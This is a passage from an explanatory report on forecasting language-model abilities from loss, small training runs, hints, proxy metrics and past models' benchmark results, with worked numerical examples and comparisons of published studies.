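The relationship between loss and benchmark scores depends heavily on the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared the first project's results on ten tasks with those of a second project, by Magnusson and colleagues, using 200 checkpoints of models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the score changed direction in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only the first project found a trend, because the second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. MMLU scores rose in both projects, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

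The two projects used somewhat different network designs, prompts and numbers of worked examples, and their versions of CommonsenseQA had different numbers of answer options. Lourie and colleagues excluded another task because one version of the testing software had the wrong answer key for it. A forecaster therefore has to check that a trend exists for the exact test and way of running it, rather than rely on someone else's curve for a benchmark of the same name.

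Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on data from only two projects and may have missed biases the projects share. They also limit their conclusion to current practice. They point out that training neural networks was once unreliable too, and that better ways of measuring and fitting may solve some of these problems.

### The choice of validation text

To compare models with different training texts, researchers have to measure their losses on the same text. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of this text can reverse which training text appears to give better benchmark scores at the same loss. They compared models trained on C4, a set of English web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mix that includes program code. They first measured the loss on held-out text from C4, then on code in 100 programming languages. The table shows the results. In the CoQA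 test, the model answers a series of questions about a passage.

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on program code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4 |
| CoQA | RedPajama | C4 |

The models and their scores are the same in both columns. The results probably differ because the C4 models had seen little code, so their loss on code was high for their general level of ability. Suppose a C4 model and a RedPajama model both score 60% on HellaSwag and have a loss of 2.8 on web text, but the C4 model has a loss of 2.4 on code and the RedPajama model has 1.4. Suppose also that a weaker RedPajama model, which scores 40% on HellaSwag, has a loss of 2.4 on code. Someone who compares the two models with a code loss of 2.4 may conclude that C4 is the better training text.

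The same problem affects loss thresholds for abilities. A regulator could standardise the text used to measure loss, but developers choose the training text and seldom publish it.

### Equal loss on the same training text

When the training text stays the same, the relationship is much more regular. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what affects this relationship. They varied the training text, tokenizer, network design, model size, length of text the model can process and settings of the training algorithm. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the right answers to benchmark questions.

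Only changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a network with a very different design, made little difference. The table shows some of the results for models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, the Pile is a mix of sources (here without copyrighted material), and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. The transformers follow the design of Meta's Llama models.

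| Training text | Network | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | MMLU answers | PIQA answers | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 2.14 | 3.94 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 2.24 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 4.51 | 4.14 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 4.46 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 5.04 | 3.73 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 5.33 | 3.76 | 4.78 |

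The models trained on the Pile and on C4 have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu and similar averages over the five benchmarks. But the Pile models have lower loss on MMLU answers, and the C4 models have lower loss on PIQA answers. So two models trained on different texts can have equal loss on a common text and still have different strengths.

The match is only approximate even with the same training text. On ARC Easy, the two models trained on FineWeb-Edu had losses of 5.27 and 5.73, a larger gap than the one between the Mamba models trained on the Pile and on C4 (6.07 and 6.34).

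One group of public models deviated from the curve, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because these models use the same parameters in their first and last layers. They also cite work in which building up a model in stages from the layers of a smaller one changed how loss translated into accuracy. The training text also has to be strictly the same, since removing duplicates from the Pile shifted the curve slightly.

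All these results are about the loss on right answers, which is the first step in calculating a multiple-choice score. Accuracy may behave differently. One Mamba model never did better than guessing on ARC Challenge, although its loss on the right answers followed the expected curve.

Accuracy followed loss across model sizes in the experiments by Du and colleagues. In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss for two placements of the normalisation layers. Both designs fell on the same curve on several tasks that were easy enough for small models, including ARC Easy. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence. Results from the fine-tuned models in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* suggest that the correspondence may not hold after post-training.

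### Why this allows comparisons but not forecasts

Suppose a developer's model has a loss of 2.40 and solves 30% of a set of programming tasks. The developer then finds a network design that reaches the same loss on the same training text with half the compute. Because models with equal loss have similar abilities, the developer can expect the new model to solve about 30% of the tasks too, and can choose the new design by comparing only the losses.

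Now suppose the developer plans a larger run and forecasts a loss of 2.20, which none of its models has reached. The correspondence implies that any two models with that loss will solve about the same share of the tasks, but it doesn't show whether that share will be 35% or 70%. This is true even if the loss forecast is accurate to within 0.2%, as Marin's was.

Lourie and colleagues write that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". They recommend that researchers who want to improve a model without predicting its abilities rely on the loss. If a new design reaches every loss with less compute, it also reaches every ability with less compute, whatever that ability is.

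Forecasting a score at a new loss requires extending the curve beyond the models that have been tested, which can be unreliable. Gadre and colleagues tested this by leaving their 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the curve that converts loss into an average error rate. With that model removed, the largest remaining one had 411 million parameters, and the error of their best forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The whole increase came from the conversion, because they had never used the 1.4-billion-parameter model to forecast the loss. The error could be much larger for a single task with a breakthrough pattern.

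The correspondence between loss and benchmark scores is least useful for a developer's largest training run, which is the most important one to predict, because that run usually aims for a lower loss than any of the developer's earlier models reached. It is more useful for predicting how an existing ability will spread. Once a large model has shown a dangerous ability, the developer can estimate how much compute a more efficient training method would need to reach the same loss, and so when smaller and cheaper models are likely to have the ability too. This works only if the training text stays much the same, because a competitor using a different mix of text could gain the ability at a higher or lower loss.

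### Giving relevant tokens more weight

If the average loss counts too many irrelevant tokens, researchers can try to give the relevant ones more weight. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, developed a way to find these weights automatically. They started by comparing two series of models whose training text came from the same sources in different proportions. With the same compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

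Two models can have the same average loss even if one is much better at predicting the tokens that require reasoning. For example, two tokens in a ten-token text might require reasoning. If one model has a loss of 1.00 on each of those two and 2.25 on each of the other eight, its average loss is 2.00. A second model with a loss of 3.00 on each of the two reasoning tokens and 1.75 on each of the others has the same average.

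Ge and colleagues calculate a weighted loss over N characters of text:

S = −(1/N) × Σ w × ln p(actual token | all earlier tokens)

The weight w varies by token. A small scoring layer, added to an existing language model with 1.8 billion parameters, sets the weights, and the rest of the model stays unchanged. Training alternates between fitting an S-shaped curve that converts S into a benchmark score and adjusting the scoring layer to reduce its prediction errors. The text consists of only 550 examples, mostly taken from the benchmarks.

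In a puzzle where people swap coloured balls, Ge and colleagues' method gave high weights to tokens that a model can predict only by tracking who has which ball. These tokens resemble the key tokens that Fang and colleagues identified, but Ge and colleagues fit separate weights for each benchmark.

They fitted the weights mostly to smaller public models and tested them on larger ones, including some with 70 billion parameters. The table gives the typical errors (root mean squared error) in percentage points. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

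| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Average loss | Loss on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

The weighted loss was far more accurate on three of these four benchmarks, and also on two sets of Chinese exam questions. On HellaSwag, the plain average did slightly better. The loss on right answers was the worst measure throughout, although it followed compute most closely in the work by Schaeffer and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Schaeffer and colleagues compared models within a family, whereas Ge and colleagues compared families with different training texts. Ge and colleagues think that these differences distort the loss on right answers.

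In a second test, they predicted the scores of their own models during training, with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. This was easier because they had used early checkpoints from the same runs to set the weights.

In both tests, the researchers measured the weighted loss on the model whose score they wanted to predict. A developer that wants a forecast before training would first have to use smaller models to predict the weighted loss, which adds another source of error. The method also needs benchmark scores from existing models to set the weights. Ge and colleagues tested it on six benchmarks that many public models already did well on. If no model yet had a dangerous ability, developers would have no successes from which to learn which tokens matter.

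## Can small training runs predict a larger model's abilities?

A developer can test its small models on the task itself, instead of starting from the general loss, and extend the trend to the larger model. This works only if the small models' results show a trend, so much of the research is about finding signs of progress in models that still fail the task.

### GPT-4's coding forecast

OpenAI took this approach with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that a computer can mark. The pass rate on a problem is the probability that a single attempt is correct. A weak model may almost never succeed, but a developer can let it try thousands of times and count the successes. OpenAI fitted this formula to the pass rates of smaller models:

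−mean of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. The formula resembles the one for loss, without an irreducible part.

Suppose k is 0.2 and a model has a typical pass rate (a geometric mean) of 5%. The left side is then 3.00. Increasing compute a thousandfold divides it by about 4, to 0.75, which raises the typical pass rate to 47%. With a tenth of the original compute, the typical pass rate would be 0.9%.

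If a model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero and the logarithm makes the left side infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then forecast GPT-4's results from models with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and OpenAI described most of the others as almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI published a graph for only one group and gave no error figures.

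Like the task selection by Gadre and colleagues, these exclusions favour abilities that small models already show. The formula also predicts the geometric mean of the pass rates rather than their average, which is the usual score. If a model has pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems, its average is 50% but its geometric mean is 30%. To predict GPT-4's score of 67% on HumanEval, a forecaster would also have needed to know how the pass rates vary between problems.

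OpenAI also gave an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision, regardless of its outcome. Among smaller models, performance had worsened with size, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Model ladders

Many tests don't give weak models thousands of attempts, and on a multiple-choice test a model can succeed by guessing. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step alternative by Bhagia and colleagues. A forecaster first uses the model ladder to predict task loss (the loss on the right answers to the test questions) from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The forecaster then fits an S-shaped curve that converts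 task loss into accuracy.

Bhagia and colleagues used a ladder of small models to predict how two larger models would score on eight tasks. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. The ladder used 1% of the target models' compute. On four tasks, the forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. Scores on those four varied a lot between neighbouring checkpoints of the same model, so part of the error was probably noise that no method could have predicted. Forecasts got worse when the team trained fewer ladder models.

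The second step can magnify errors from the first. Suppose that on a test with four options,

accuracy = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(8(ℓ − 1)))

where ℓ is the task loss. If the forecaster predicts a task loss of 1.00 and the model reaches only 1.05, the forecast is 62.5% and the result is 55%. The same error on the flat part of the curve, between 1.50 and 1.55, changes the accuracy by less than half a point. A forecast is therefore most fragile when the model is in the middle of gaining the ability.

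The second step also fails if all the ladder models are still on the flat part. The Marin team, which predicted the loss of its largest Delphi model to within 0.2%, describes one way around this in *About Delphi*. The team uses the small Delphi models to forecast a smooth measure, such as bits per byte on worked solutions. It then converts that measure into accuracy with a curve fitted to other developers' models, some of which already do well on the test.

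van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested this method on GSM8K, the set of school math problems. When they fitted both steps to Delphi's smaller models alone, the forecast for the largest model stayed close to zero, and was 16 to 24 points too low. When they added eleven outside models, the second step worked well. But if they left out enough of the larger Delphi models, the forecast of bits per byte became slightly wrong, and the largest model was near the steepest part of the accuracy curve. A developer training the most capable model in the world also has no stronger models to borrow from.

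### Giving small models hints

van Adrichem and colleagues propose making the test easier until small models can pass some of it. They do this in four steps:

1. Take a worked solution to each problem and remove the final answer.
2. Test every small model at many hint levels, from no help to a complete solution (still without its final answer).
3. Fit one formula to all these scores, with the model's scale and the hint level as inputs.
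4. Put the large model's scale into the formula and set the hint level to zero.

They tried three kinds of hint. Truncation shows the model the first part of the solution. Masking shows it the whole solution with some words hidden at random. Logit mixing shows the solution to a stronger model, the teacher, and adds the teacher's scores for each possible next token to the small model's scores. A higher hint level gives the teacher more influence.

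The formula is

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e^(−z))), with z = β₁c + β₂H + β₃

Here c is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and H is the hint level. A is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, B is its lower end, and F is a floor for models that have not yet begun to improve. The researchers estimate A, B, F and the three β values from the small models. Because c and H are terms in the same sum, an increase in one has the same effect as a proportional increase in the other.

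Suppose A is 1, B and F are 0, β₁ is 1.5, β₂ is 8 and β₃ is −35.6. The formula then gives these scores:

| Training compute | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.1% | 4% | 25% |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.4% | 17% | 60% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 25% | 95% | 99% |

The two small models perform almost identically without hints, but with hints their performance differs enough to estimate the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. In this example, that increase improves performance as much as raising the hint level by 0.1875, so the smallest model with a hint level of 0.75 does as well as a model with 10,000 times its compute and no hint.

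Some kinds of help don't provide this information. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried giving models the right answer with probability H. At any given H, all models that score zero without help then get the same score, so the results don't show which is closer to solving the problems. A useful hint has to leave part of the problem for the model to solve, so that better models score higher.

### How accurate are the hinted forecasts?

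The strongest result is for Delphi on GSM8K, with logit mixing. The largest model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, solved 25.9% of the problems. A law fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP predicted this score to within 3 percentage points, although every model trained with less than 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2% without hints.

An ordinary curve fitted to the unhinted scores of the same models was 13 points too low. Adding models with up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. With just the three smallest models, all with at least 5,600 times less compute than the target, the curve was instead too high. When the scores are nearly flat, small random differences determine where the curve goes.

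The hinted forecasts also depended on having enough runs. Delphi originally had one run at most compute budgets. van Adrichem and colleagues added runs with different random seeds and at two extra budgets, and averaged the results. Across nine choices of which models to include, the mean error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when using only the original seed at each budget.

The simpler hints need no teacher but were less reliable on Delphi. Models trained with less than 10²² FLOP got at most 12% of the problems right under truncation, even when they could read the full solution. In extrapolations beyond ten times the compute, masking gave forecasts that were much too low and truncation gave forecasts that were much too high. Averaging the two worked better because the errors partly cancelled. It is unclear whether the errors would also be in opposite directions on another test.

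The team also tested four families of finished, post-trained models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemma) on harder problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions. Across all families and benchmarks, including Delphi, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Part of this improvement is due to how badly the ordinary curve can fail. When the researchers fitted it to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, it forecast nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

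The main results leave out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, because the researchers considered them trivial to predict. But a forecaster does not know in advance that the largest model will also fail. A prediction of 20% in such a case would be a false alarm, and because these cases are excluded, the median error doesn't measure how often hints lead to false alarms. The main results also exclude cases in which every model scored above zero, where ordinary methods have more information to use.

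Another limit is that the method needs worked solutions or a capable teacher. Frontier models wrote the solutions for the AIME and HLE problems, which they could already solve. For an ability that no model has, experts would have to write them. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that a hint for an agent could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish. A developer might then test whether a small model can complete the last few steps of a cyberattack. The team did not try this or any other safety test, and somebody would first have to carry out the attack successfully.

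### Learning from the records of other runs

All the methods so far assume a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network to recognise how scores usually develop. They used 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each with results on 66 tasks. To forecast a new run, the network takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model currently gives to 256,000 tokens of text. It then predicts the scores for the rest of the run, with a range.

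Hu and colleagues tested it on runs with new random seeds and on models trained on C4, a dataset they had kept out of the training records. They also tested it on public models with up to 12 billion parameters, including one with a different network design. The average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves that convert loss into accuracy. When they withheld 13 of the tasks from training, the error on those tasks did not rise. About 78% of the results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%.

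The researchers gave the S-shaped curves the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. But only the neural network used the early scores of the run being forecast. When the researchers removed the token probabilities and gave the network only scores, about 90% of the improvement remained. Much of the network's advantage may therefore come from using the run's early scores.

An average error of 2 points is also less impressive on tasks where scores barely change. On MMLU, the network's error was 2.0 points, but always guessing the average score from the training records gave an error of only 3.9. On HellaSwag, the errors were 0.5 and 6.6, so the network had learned something useful there. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the errors were 5.3 and 7.0. All 66 tasks ask models to choose an answer, and the researchers note that performance may develop differently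 on tasks where models write their own.

### Measuring how models read expert solutions

A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise a good next step. Patel and colleagues use this to build proxy metrics, which stand in for the test score. They give a model a problem and a solution written by an expert or a stronger model. At every token of the solution, they record ten statistics, such as whether the actual token was among the model's top five predictions. They then average each statistic in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens. This produces 80 proxies from a single reading of the solution, without the model writing anything.

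Proxies worked well for comparing training texts. The researchers ranked 25 texts by how well models with 4 million parameters followed the solutions, and compared the ranking with the test scores of models with 1 billion parameters trained on the same texts. The best proxy put more than 85% of the pairs of texts in the right order, using about 1/100,000 of the larger models' compute. Testing small models directly would take over a tenth of the larger models' compute to do as well. However, a ranking doesn't predict how high the scores will be.

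Patel and colleagues forecast scores using checkpoints from OLMo-3-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and tested the forecasts at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The table shows some of the errors in percentage points. OpenBookQA tests models on elementary science questions.

| Task | Proxy | General loss | Training steps |
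|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten tasks | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxies were best on average, but they were best on only five of the ten tasks. The researchers describe the proxies' results on the other five as comparable to the best method's, which is generous for OpenBookQA and ARC Easy.

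As with the weighted loss of Ge and colleagues, the comparison appears to use the proxy value from the final checkpoint, which a real forecaster would have to predict first. In a separate test, the team extrapolated proxies to about four times the compute, with an error of about 3% of the proxies' range over training. All these extrapolations follow a single model through training. A forecast made before training needs the same curves to hold from small models to large ones, and Patel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether they do.

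In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) train a small network, called a probe, to estimate from a checkpoint's internal activity, instead of its guesses, whether it will solve each problem. This cuts evaluation time from about an hour to three minutes, and a probe trained on an early checkpoint also works on later ones. Because the probe can only read a checkpoint that already exists, the method makes it faster to test a model often during training but does not forecast its abilities.

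### Forecasts from the start of a run

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* tests language models on 682 public training runs. The models receive the first 20% of each run, along with its settings, description and code, and forecast the rest. Each forecast gets a skill score, where 0 means no improvement on repeating the last observed value and 1 means a perfect forecast.

The best language model reached a skill of 0.66 on the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, and the best conventional curve-fitting method reached 0.62. The difference was larger on reinforcement learning curves, which mostly show the reward a model earns on its tasks. The best language model reached 0.43 on these, and the best curve-fitting method reached 0.13. About a third of that model's advantage over curve fitting came from reading the description and code. Reward is closer to ability than pretraining loss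 is, but a skill of 0.43 still leaves more than half of the simple forecast's error.

None of the methods could reliably predict which runs would fail. A method can be accurate on ordinary runs and still miss unusual events.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when a model would suddenly develop induction, the ability to continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. For example, if "Darwin" followed "Charles" before, the model predicts "Darwin" the next time it sees "Charles". Models usually first develop another component, which looks back at the previous token, and Howe used this component as an early warning that induction would follow.

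Howe trained 30 small transformers by the same recipe on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the run, and runs with earlier alarms also gained the ability earlier. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the ability was already emerging.

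Howe then settled on the rule that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and trained new models to test it. The rule was right for all 10 runs of a wider model and for 9 of 10 runs in a different artificial language. Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, for instance because their training text contained no repetition. None of the six such models in these two tests set off the alarm.

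Two further experiments exposed weaknesses in the rule:

- In a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all 10 runs that could not learn induction. An alarm that also required early signs of copying gave no false alarms.
- Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the warning period more than twice as long, so a fixed number of steps no longer worked. Across 80 runs, induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm came.

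Howe also tested the revised rule by predicting in advance that induction would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,000, that means between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The prediction was correct for all five new runs at another learning rate.

Earlier attempts, on different tasks, were less successful. These involved grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. On one set of arithmetic runs, no method could keep the false-alarm rate below 5%. Thresholds that worked on arithmetic failed on images, or vice versa. One promising signal gave false alarms when Howe tested it on new runs.

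The method depends on knowing beforehand what to look for inside the model, as in the experiments by Naidu and colleagues. A developer also usually trains one large model, not dozens, and has no matching runs in which the ability cannot appear. Even where the method works, the warning comes after most of the training is done. If the same proportion held for a four-month run and the ability appeared at the end, the developer would have less than three weeks' notice.

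### Which forecasts came before the result?

In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a forecast for any later model, although it may have made some privately.

Its closest public work seems to be *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which researchers run a finished model on simulated conversations based on real use and count how often it misbehaves. They use this rate to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, and later check the forecast. The method can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but not whether to train it.

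The Marin team has registered forecasts before training, but apparently only for loss. In addition to the Delphi forecast, the team registered another, which *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes. It was for a model with 129 billion parameters that uses 16 billion of them for each token. The team predicted a loss of 2.252, and the actual loss was lower. Marin also forecasts Delphi's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, but describes only the loss forecast as registered in advance.

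Tests on finished models can benefit from hindsight. When van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing on the Qwen2.5 models, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones with the same hint. A correction reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but they say they chose it after seeing the problem and don't present it as part of their method. Someone forecasting a model that didn't exist yet might not have known that a correction was needed.

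The next table compares the main tests. Unless noted otherwise, the distance is the target's compute or training steps divided by those of the largest or latest model used in the fit.

| Forecast | What the researchers held out | Distance | Made before the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, coding | GPT-4's pass rates, without the 15 hardest problems | At least 1,000 times | Yes, registered before training ended |
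| Bhagia and colleagues, model ladder | Two larger models on eight tasks | Whole ladder used 1% of the targets' compute | No registration reported |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, hints | Delphi's largest model on GSM8K | 1,000 times | No |
| Hu and colleagues, learned predictor | The last 80% of runs, some with new data, designs or tasks | Up to 5 times, within a run | No |
| Patel and colleagues, proxy metrics | The final checkpoint of one run | About 18 times, within a run | No |
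| *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* | The last 80% of 682 runs | Up to 5 times, within a run | No |
| Howe, induction | 25 new runs in three tests | Alarm about five-sixths of the way to the ability | Yes, rule fixed before the runs |

Howe kept the registration in a public code repository, not with an independent body. Both registered forecasts also relied on models that had already succeeded. OpenAI excluded problems that its smaller models could not solve, and Howe set the rule using 30 models that had all learned induction. Hints come closer to forecasting an ability that small models lack, but nobody has published a test of them on a model that had not yet been trained.

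## Can past models' results predict the next ones?

Only a developer can train a model ladder for its next model. Governments, independent evaluators and competitors have to work from models that already exist. These models' scores are often public even when their size and training compute are secret, so outsiders can look for patterns across many developers' models and use them to predict the scores of larger or later models.

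### A few measures of general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses this pattern to forecast scores without training any models. It applies principal component analysis to the results of 77 public base models from 21 families on benchmarks such as MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K. This method finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Two more, which mostly reflected mathematics and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

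Within a family, where a developer uses similar methods at several scales, these measures rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ × log C + ν

S is the measure of ability and C is the training compute. The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more ability from the same compute. An S-shaped curve then converts S into a score on a new task:

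score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βS + α)))

The constants β and α depend on the task but not on the family, so a forecaster can fit them to every available model at once. The full method uses three measures of ability, but one is enough for an example. Let θ be 1 for two families (with base-10 logarithms), ν be −22 for family A and −21.5 for family B, β be 2 and α be −4:

| Training compute | Family A: ability | Family A: score | Family B: ability | Family B: score |
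|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 1.0 | 12% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.0 | 50% | 2.5 | 73% |

A single curve of score against ability fits both families, but a curve of score against compute would fall between them.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and forecast the results of the other 30. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. For the arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level, because too many of the smaller models already had near-perfect scores. The forecasts were accurate even when the models used for fitting did poorly, and had a much lower mean squared error than forecasts from compute alone.

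The team also published its fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas still worked, but each forecast started from the new model's own benchmark scores. The check therefore showed that a model's general ability predicts its performance on a particular task, but not that anyone could have predicted the general ability.

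There is less evidence on agents. Ruan and colleagues used the results of much weaker models to forecast those of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection of agent tasks, and of GPT-4 on another. The forecasts were accurate, but there were only three.

This method could save evaluators money on expensive tests. In one experiment, 12 well-chosen models gave about the same accuracy as all 47, so an evaluator could run a costly cybersecurity test on a dozen models, then estimate a new model's result from its ordinary benchmark scores. As with a model ladder, this works only if some of the dozen make progress on the test.

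### What a compute budget can buy

People use models that have been post-trained, and post-training can produce very different scores from the same base model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how high the scores of post-trained models reach at each level of pretraining compute. Using about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones on six benchmarks, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models should fall below. They did not use the maximum scores because a few unusual results could then have determined the curve.

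At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A developer with that much compute can treat these scores as ambitious but realistic targets.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether curves fitted to one period's models still held for the next period's models. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The mathematics curve kept moving up, meaning that newer models reached higher scores with the same compute. The IFEval curve shifted less.

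These results are less impressive than they sound. Only 2% of models should exceed the curve, so an error of 2 percentage points can mean that 4% do. Across all six benchmarks, the S-shaped curve had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The periods after the first were only three months long, and the researchers tested the curves only at levels of compute that both periods covered, so the study provides little evidence about models larger than any before them. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of training recipe could raise the whole curve.

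### Forecasting the best agents

Developers of leading models seldom publish their training compute, but release dates are public. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts from compute with forecasts from release dates. It predicted scores both directly and in two steps, first predicting a measure of general ability and then using that to predict the score. The measure was either the main combination of benchmark scores from the work by Ruan and colleagues or an Elo rating, which is based on people choosing between two models' answers.

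They tested all six methods on 38 models by fitting them to older models and forecasting newer ones. The table gives the typical errors for the best models of each period, in percentage points:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release dates worked better than compute in both two-step methods, perhaps because they also reflect improvements in training. But there were few leading models to test, so the differences between methods are uncertain. When the researchers used a model's actual combined score instead of forecasting its general ability, the error across all models was 6.8 points. So a forecaster who knew a model's general ability exactly would still make sizeable errors on particular benchmarks.

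Pimpale and colleagues used dates and Elo ratings for their real forecasts, because both were public for nearly all leading models. They made separate forecasts for a simple agent setup and for the best published setups. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with the simple setup and 62% with the best one.

Apollo Research (2025), the safety organisation where most of the team worked, published the forecasts in a summary with the same title. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises from professional-level competitions.

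| Benchmark | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best setup | Date of 90% with the best setup (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

The team also forecast that agents would match experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, around December 2026. The forecast's interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be useful for planning.

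Early progress on SWE-bench Verified was close to the forecast for the best setups. The forecast scores were 87% for January 2026 and 90% for March, and a curve through them implies a little under 80% for August 2025. The best score that August was about 75%, according to a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

Progress on Cybench was much faster than the forecast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview essentially saturated the benchmark, according to Epoch AI. If that means a score of at least 90%, agents reached that score eight months before the forecast date, at the earliest edge of the interval. The team had warned that its forecasts might be too conservative. Nearly all its data came from models that did not use extra compute to reason before answering, and developers were already moving to models that did.

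### The length of tasks that models can complete

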